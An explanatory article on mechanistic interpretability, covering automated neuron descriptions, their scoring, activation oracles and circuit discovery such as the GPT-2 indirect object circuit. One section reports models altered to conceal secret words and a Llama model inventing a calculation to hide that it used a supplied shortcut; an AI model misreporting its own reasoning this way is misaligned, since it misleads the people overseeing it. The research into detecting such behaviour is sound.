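# From describing single neurons to explaining circuits in language models

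## What it means to explain how neurons work together

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

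One way to study a language model is to describe its neurons, which are small computing units, one at a time by the text on which each becomes active. Language models can now write these descriptions automatically. But a description such as "active on full stops" doesn't show what made the neuron active or how its activity affected the rest of the model. Explaining how neurons work together means finding out which neurons affect which others, and what they compute as a group.

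### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a long list of numbers) that the model updates layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and all of them act on the stream only by adding to it. Write r for the stream at one token, a for the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m for the output of its MLP. Leaving out some rescaling, layer i then computes

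rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

Because each part only adds, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. All layers exchange information through it, and it does no processing of its own.

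Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, uses the scores to average information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Separate weights in the head determine where the information comes from and what information moves. These weights stay the same for every text, but the scores change.

An MLP neuron works at a single token. It compares the stream with its input weights, w, and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero:

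activation = σ(w · r + b)

Here b is a constant that training also sets. The neuron then multiplies its output weights, v, by the activation and adds the product to the stream. Newer models use more elaborate formulas, but the activation still varies from token to token while the weights stay the same. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large.

A neuron can affect a later one directly through the stream. The earlier neuron pushes the stream along its v, and the later neuron measures the stream along its own w, so the product v · w gives the strength of their direct connection at one token, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The earlier neuron can also affect the later one indirectly, through the heads and neurons in between. All these connections share a stream that has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. An MLP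 layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have added their outputs to the stream, and about 100 times as many have yet to read from it.

### Why one neuron can mean several things

Some neurons stand for one thing, but others respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. They also discussed a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had a hidden property in common, they looked at images generated to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element.

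Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic, and the connections between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately. The problem seems to be worse in language models than in vision networks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

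Olah and colleagues observed this mixing in InceptionV1. One layer contains a car neuron, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This arrangement, called superposition, lets the network use fewer neurons, and later layers can still recover which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

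Geometry allows a network to store more properties than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions, and varied how often each property was present. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing extra properties causes interference, because one active property looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference falls as properties become rarer, because they seldom occur together.

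That large language models also use superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are not proof of it, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each property its own.

Whether or not superposition explains them, polysemantic neurons have led many researchers to use features as their units of analysis. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a particular mixture of neurons, that represents one property of the input or output. The term is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. In practice, researchers often find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions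 from a large dictionary.

This substitution leaves an error that has no interpretation, because the dictionary reproduces the activations imperfectly. It may also be less necessary than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) held most of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP neurons at their average activation and tested whether the model still made verbs agree with their subjects. Leaving about 200 neurons active preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and a dictionary of features needed about as many units. The task is simple, but the result is a good reason to keep studying neurons alongside features.

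### Four questions about a neuron that fires on full stops

Suppose a neuron activates strongly on every full stop and hardly at all elsewhere. We then know *when* it fires, at least in the texts that someone has checked.

Explaining what makes a neuron fire requires looking at everything upstream of it. A neuron that fires on full stops might respond only to the full stop's own starting vector. Or an attention head might first bring in information from the preceding word, so that the neuron stays silent after "Dr." and fires only at the end of a sentence. On texts without abbreviations, the two neurons would fire in the same places. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that examples of text on which a component fires strongly give a correlational explanation of its activity, and that a causal explanation needs other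 methods.

OpenAI itself said the gap was in explaining *what a neuron changes downstream*, and gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The label "fires on full stops" would be accurate whether the neuron was signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter or counting sentences. In the first case, one would expect the neuron to raise the logits of capitalised words straight away. In the second, it might have no visible effect on the next word and matter only much later, say when the model has to stop after three sentences.

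Researchers can measure both the causes and the effects of a neuron's activation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's input attribution as the part of its activation that traces back to each input token, and its output contribution as the part of each output logit that traces back to the neuron. Both come from gradients, which measure how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. Two neurons can match on one measure and differ on the other. For example, the *ADAG* team often saw units with similar input attributions push the output in opposite directions.

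Even a full list of a neuron's causes and effects doesn't show *what role the neuron plays in a whole computation*. Suppose the full-stop neuron does feed a sentence counter. For the model to stop after three sentences, other parts have to carry the number three forward from the instruction, compare it with the count, and raise the logit of the token that ends the text. An explanation of what the counting is for has to include those parts.

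### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

The full-stop example comes from OpenAI's May 2023 announcement of an automated labelling method. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write and score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations described a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text, and covered neither the neuron's downstream effects nor the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Even an explanation with a high score might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only described a correlation. The method that OpenAI ran on every neuron worked from activations, but the paper's list of contributions also credits Dan Mossing with tools for viewing connection weights between neurons, and Jeff Wu with early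 experiments that scored explanations by ablation, which removes a neuron's output to see what changes.

OpenAI eventually wanted to go much further and "automatically find and explain entire neural circuits", in which neurons and attention heads work together to implement complex behaviours. It would do this with AI models that form, test and revise hypotheses of any kind, as a human interpretability researcher does. In remarks to TechCrunch at the time, preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, Wu, who led the team, said the hope was for good explanations of the models' overall behaviour, including "how certain neurons affect other neurons".

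The 2023 method labelled each of 307,200 neurons separately, and no part of it explained how they work together. Better labels would still describe only when each neuron fires.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

The word "circuit" in OpenAI's statement comes from the work on vision networks. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features (which could be single neurons) and the weights that connect them from one layer to the next. One example is their car detector, which takes input from wheel and window detectors. They held that someone who knew what the features at both ends stood for could read an algorithm directly off the weights. They considered this reading falsifiable because it predicts what editing those weights will do.

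In a transformer, any layer can affect any later one through the residual stream, and attention heads link different tokens in ways that depend on the text. Researchers therefore now define a circuit more loosely, as a subgraph of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes may be neurons, features, attention heads or whole layers, and its edges represent influence between them, whether or not a single weight carries that influence. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research. One looks across a whole dataset for the components behind a capability, such as comparing two numbers, and the other traces how the model reached its answer on one prompt.

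The choice of node affects the conclusions drawn from a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of larger components. The larger components recur across many tasks, so a circuit made of them may reveal little about what distinguishes one task from others, but a circuit of neurons may fail to characterise a task as a whole.

OpenAI's phrase "find and explain" covers two tasks that researchers have since separated. Circuit localisation identifies which components and connections belong to a circuit, and circuit explanation describes what those components do and how they work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of a two-layer transformer that computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of tokens so far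 that were the letter x. Localisation identifies the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. The explanation is that the MLP marks each token as an x or not, and the head combines the marks into a running fraction.

Automation has gone much further in finding a circuit's components than in explaining how they work together. Software can now systematically remove or swap components, or estimate the effect of doing so, and return the ones that matter. Khan and colleagues describe explanation as still largely manual, and Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, call it the less explored stage. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the usual order of work "where-then-what" and adds that most methods that search for whole sets of components at once identify which ones matter but not how they contribute. *ADAG* notes that a researcher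 with a verified circuit may still not know whether its steps form an algorithm that a person could follow, or whether the circuit helps explain other outputs.

An explanation also implies more specific predictions than a list of parts does. Sharkey and colleagues argue that any description of a component's role is a hypothesis until it has made good predictions about the network, and they criticize interpretability researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. In the fraction example, if the MLP marks each x and the head averages the marks, then switching one mark from "not x" to "x" should raise the model's answer at every later position n by exactly 1/n. Someone who knew only the names of the two parts could predict that interfering with them would change something, but not what.

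## Descriptions drawn from when a neuron activates

In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) distinguish three roles for the models in OpenAI's 2023 method. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contained the neurons to explain. An explainer wrote a short phrase about each neuron, and a simulator predicted the neuron's activations from that phrase alone. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

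### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 samples of text and picked out, for each neuron, the 20 on which it fired most strongly. The explainer received these as lists of tokens, each next to its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and returned a phrase such as "full stops". The simulator then received the phrase and some text without its activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the simulated ones, s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

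score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron fires only on full stops that end a sentence, and the explainer has called it a neuron for full stops. With invented numbers, a test on five tokens might go like this:

| Token | Dr | . | Lee | left | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(80 × 120), or about 98, so the score is 0.61. The phrase "full stops that end a sentence" would have scored 1. But on "She left. He stayed." both phrases score 1, because they agree on every full stop in that text.

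OpenAI reported that explanations for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger subject models, which was discouraging for a method meant for the largest models.

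Part of the difficulty came from using neurons as the units to explain. OpenAI also searched for directions in activation space that were easy to explain, by repeatedly writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it better. In layer 10, this raised the average score to 0.718. But the search selected directions for being explainable, so the higher score isn't evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them.

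### Why a high score can hide a poor description

A correlation computed on a few samples can miss large errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each GPT-4 score was computed from ten samples, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in the samples. If one sample in 1,000 contains it, five random samples will include it about 0.5% of the time.

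They then looked for such mistakes directly in 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that their explanations covered. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The explanations also covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. Among these 300, the original score did not predict which explanations would do well (the correlation was −0.1).

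Vague wording makes errors harder to identify. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", it's unclear whether "related" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza.

The choice of text can also mislead researchers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. The same happened with combinations of neurons, so moving from neurons to features doesn't remove the problem. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrowness of common text collections, which cover only a small fraction of possible English sentences. A clean pattern found using one collection may therefore reflect the collection as much as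 the neuron.

Later work with sparse autoencoders shows that the number of features that fire can depend heavily on the text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of the features in one large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired on a 10-million-token sample of web text. That share fell to 1% on text closer to the dictionary's training data.

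Top activations also give a poor picture of a neuron's ordinary behaviour. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on neurons firing at moderate levels, which descriptions written from the strongest examples might not cover. This matters for circuits because a neuron can take part in one without firing near its maximum.

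### Cheaper descriptions and stricter scores

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, kept OpenAI's three steps but trained models specially for them. They sampled many candidate descriptions per neuron, scored them with a small trained simulator, and then trained a new explainer on the best ones. For one neuron, the five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86.

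The system described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in all. On a sample that the team also labelled by hand, the automatic descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. But the system chose each description for its simulation score, so the descriptions may have flaws that the score doesn't measure.

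Paulo and colleagues changed how descriptions are scored, treating a description as a classifier that should separate text on which a feature fires from text on which it doesn't. In a 2024 post on the method, the research group EleutherAI used the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every "stop", while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Scoring by simulation tends not to penalize the broad description.

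For its *detection* score, the team shows a language model whole passages and asks which should activate the feature. For *fuzzing*, the team marks individual tokens in the passages, some correctly and some not, and asks the model to pick out the passages with the correct marks. A vague description of context can pass detection but fail fuzzing, while one that names the right token but leaves out the context may pass fuzzing but fail detection. Both methods are at least five times cheaper than simulation. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

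Because these scores take little compute, the team could test descriptions on weak activations as well as strong ones. Descriptions written only from the strongest activations were precise but missed many weaker ones. Those written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Using a stronger model to write the descriptions made little difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B and from a human, though the team had not tuned its prompts for Claude.

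Polysemantic neurons are a separate difficulty because a single phrase can't cover several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to sort a neuron's activating examples into groups, describe each group, and revise the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's real activations. The resulting descriptions predict activations significantly better than one written in a single pass, but they still only describe when the neuron fires.

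### Whether descriptions predict effects

Bills and colleagues did try a score that involved the subject model's output. In *ablation scoring*, as Atkinson and Feucht set it out, one runs GPT-2 XL with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measures how far the next-token predictions move. One then does the same with the neuron held at its average activation. If D is the average distance between the changed and the original predictions,

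ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Ablation scoring gives a 1 to simulated activations that leave the model's predictions unchanged and a 0 to ones that do no better than the neuron's average activation. If the simulated activations shifted the predictions by 0.02 and the average shifted them by 0.08, the score would be 0.75. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, and the simple correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable substitute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation.

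Unlike plain correlation, ablation scoring penalises errors in proportion to how much they change the model's output, but it still tests a description of inputs. The description "full stops" could get a perfect score whether the neuron promoted a capital letter or helped count sentences, because the simulator only has to reproduce the activations, and GPT-2 XL computes their effects. Ablation scoring can, however, expose what top activations leave out. In image networks, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reported ablation scores more than three times those of existing methods. Its explanations covered several roles of a neuron, only some of which the highest activations would have revealed.

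Huang and colleagues asked whether a neuron carries the concept in its explanation from the input to the output. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". They use activation patching, which here means running GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but replacing the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

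The tests used tasks such as comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and recalling capital cities, and patched both single neurons and groups. The team chose groups at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, patching the groups chosen by explanation changed the answer about as often as patching random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers changed the answer more often than random neurons, but far less often than neurons chosen by their activations.

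Activations did contain useful clues about which neurons mattered. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-4 lost much of that information when it turned activations into phrases. The team found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it alone. The result also concerns the 2023 explanations, and Transluce's descriptions are more accurate about which inputs activate a neuron.

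Some units are hard to describe by their inputs. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but the tokens it promoted most were the female pronouns "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a weak trend of this kind. They amplified features in Gemma 2 9B while it generated text, and scored how well a description fitted the result. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test.

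Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote descriptions from outputs in two ways. The cheaper one, VocabProj, takes the direction v that a neuron or feature adds to the residual stream, rescales it as the model does after its last layer, and multiplies it by the matrix U that turns the stream into logits:

logits = U · normalise(v)

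An explainer writes the description from the tokens with the highest and lowest values. This method needs one matrix multiplication and no text. But it leaves out what later layers do with v, and it works less well in early layers, which have more of the network after them. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes on the model. It fixes the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

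The team then tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model wrote one set of texts with the feature amplified and two more sets, each with a different feature amplified. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Descriptions from top activations did better on the input test and those from outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds generally did best on both tests.

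In the paper's comparison of the two kinds of description for 100 features, 41% were similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature in the paper activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Only together do the two descriptions suggest that it is a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

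Output descriptions also helped activate features that had seemed dead. Prompts built from the promoted and suppressed tokens activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those tested in MLP layers.

If the neuron that fires on full stops makes a capital letter more likely to follow, both methods should detect that effect. They would probably miss a neuron that counts sentences, because random prompts rarely contain an instruction to stop after a set number of sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods work poorly for anything that can't be expressed naturally in vocabulary tokens, such as a position in the text.

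In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed the field and found a growing demand for causal evaluation. But they list only three studies that use interventions or steering, compared with eleven that score descriptions by correlation with a simulator. They add that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description.

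### Models trained to answer questions about activations

A newer approach dispenses with fixed descriptions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The oracle begins as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after its second layer the software adds an activation vector v to the oracle's own stream h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

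h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions the subject model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and must predict the words just before or after it. The answers for this last kind come from the text itself, so the number of possible examples is practically unlimited.

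The main tests used models altered to conceal information. In one, the researchers asked the oracle for a secret word that altered versions of Gemma 2 9B hinted at but never stated. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles equalled or beat every earlier method on three, including methods that rely only on the model's text responses. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these altered models.

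Activations, however, contain a good deal of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may simply reconstruct that text and answer from it. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracles for facts that the text did not contain, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were therefore extracting something beyond the text, though not reliably. The team also warns that oracles often guess wrongly without expressing uncertainty.

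*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still treats text inversion as a serious obstacle to evaluating activation oracles. It finds faults in two of the three kinds of training data and proposes a better set of conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger injected signal.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) added a step that people can inspect. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to the 16 most active entries in a dictionary of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, which does not receive the original activations, answers questions from those concepts. The two train together on web text, where the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the previous 16. The decoder then trains on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user.

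In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a question about a large prime number, along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. They had checked that the model couldn't answer without it. When asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often, especially when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit. But the activations came from the user's message, where the shortcut was written out, so the decoder could have inferred that the model used it from the shortcut's presence alone. The comparison with and without the shortcut, rather than the decoder's output, established that the model relied on it.

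Another case shows how much depends on such outside evidence. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but when asked whether the assistant was more worried about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description that began "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts". The team counts this as corroboration, but concedes that it is hard to design an experiment to test why the model refused. The corroboration is weak because a concept that also fires on full stops may be active for reasons unrelated to the law.

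Llama also tends to say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked about the model's internal state, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. The decoder's answers don't show that dates helped cause the error. The evidence for that comes from a separate experiment in earlier work at Transluce, where suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

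No amount of training would let an oracle determine what caused an activation from the activation alone, because the residual stream is a running sum and many different sets of parts could produce the same vector. An oracle that correctly answers "the secret word is moon" has found information at that point in the network. It might also guess which attention head put it there, based on what usually happens in such models, but researchers would have to change the head to check. Karvonen and colleagues accept, in exchange for a simple interface, that oracles don't expose mechanisms or let researchers check a hypothesis through targeted interventions.

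Descriptions drawn from when neurons activate also can't show how components affect one another. Suppose one neuron is correctly labeled "end of sentence", another in a later layer is correctly labeled "a capital letter comes next", and the two always fire together. The earlier neuron may drive the later one, or a third component may drive both, in which case silencing the earlier neuron would leave the later one unchanged. The labels and an oracle's answers about either neuron would be equally accurate in both cases. OpenAI's viewer for connection weights could have shown whether a direct link existed, but the explanations didn't use it. Finding out whether the link matters when the model runs requires changing the earlier neuron's activation and observing the later one.

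## Interventions that show which components matter

Ablation is the simplest way to intervene on a component. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's output with a fixed value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and compares the final logits with the original ones. If the logit of the right answer falls, the component mattered on that prompt.

Setting a component's output to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.

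Activation patching, as in the earlier test with years, takes the replacement output from a second prompt. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". While the model processes this prompt, a researcher can replace one component's output with its output from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The prompts differ only in whether the subject is plural, so a fall in the model's preference for "are" shows that the component carries information that depends on the plural. A researcher can also patch from the original prompt into the corrupted run to test whether one component is enough to restore the preference for "are".

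Neither method shows *how* a component has its effect, because everything after it receives the change. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, confines the change to a chosen route. To test whether an attention head h directly affects a later head r, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, and store the activations from both.
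2. Run the original prompt again with h set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record the input that r would now receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only r's input to the recorded one, and let everything after r respond.

With the other heads frozen, h can reach r only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the answer changes in the last step, h affects it through r. The same reasoning applies to an "end of sentence" neuron and a later "capital letter comes next" neuron that always fire together. Ablating the earlier neuron shows whether it affects the next word, and patching only the path between the two shows whether that effect passes through the later one.

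### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One could find it by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and giving the other.

The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names. In 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all the prompts. This logit difference was the main measure of performance. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and none was the obvious answer.

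The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, S stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | copies information about John to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | passes on where John appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | passes on the same position by another route |
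| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if they are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the heads in reverse order, starting from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits revealed the name movers. To check that these heads copy names, they took the representation of a name, passed it through a name mover's output weights and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers work the same way with the sign reversed. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model's predictions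 less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

That left the question of why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. Patching paths into their queries, the part of a head that determines what it looks for, led to the S-inhibition heads. These heads write two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. To separate the signals, the team patched in outputs from prompts with swapped or random names. The logit difference was approximately

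2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is intact, random or inverted. With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. Inverting only the position gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99, so the model now prefers "John". GPT-2 small therefore relies more on where the repeated name was than on which name it was. Further path patching traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads.

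Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit in three ways. One test measured *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. When they mean-ablated the other heads, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, removing any set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M should affect them equally. Writing F for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

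|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that built K one head at a time to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something important. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several classes in ways that were hard to interpret.

*Minimality* means that every head is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose that head's contribution. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little more.

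The three tests can rank circuits differently. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. But it did much worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

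The analysis covered only attention heads and left all the MLPs intact. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the task impossible. So even in this well-studied case, the role of the MLP neurons is unexplained.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the indirect object circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. Taking heads and MLPs as the nodes, it starts at the output and works backwards, replacing what each edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the graph's predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If G is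 the full model and H is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC permanently deletes an edge e when

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. ACDC was worse at finding components that make the right answer less likely. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers entirely when it optimised the logit difference. When it used the KL divergence instead, it found them only at very low thresholds.

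ACDC is slow because each edge needs its own forward pass, meaning a run of the model from input to output. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects from gradients instead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, then the effect of patching an edge is approximately

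ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

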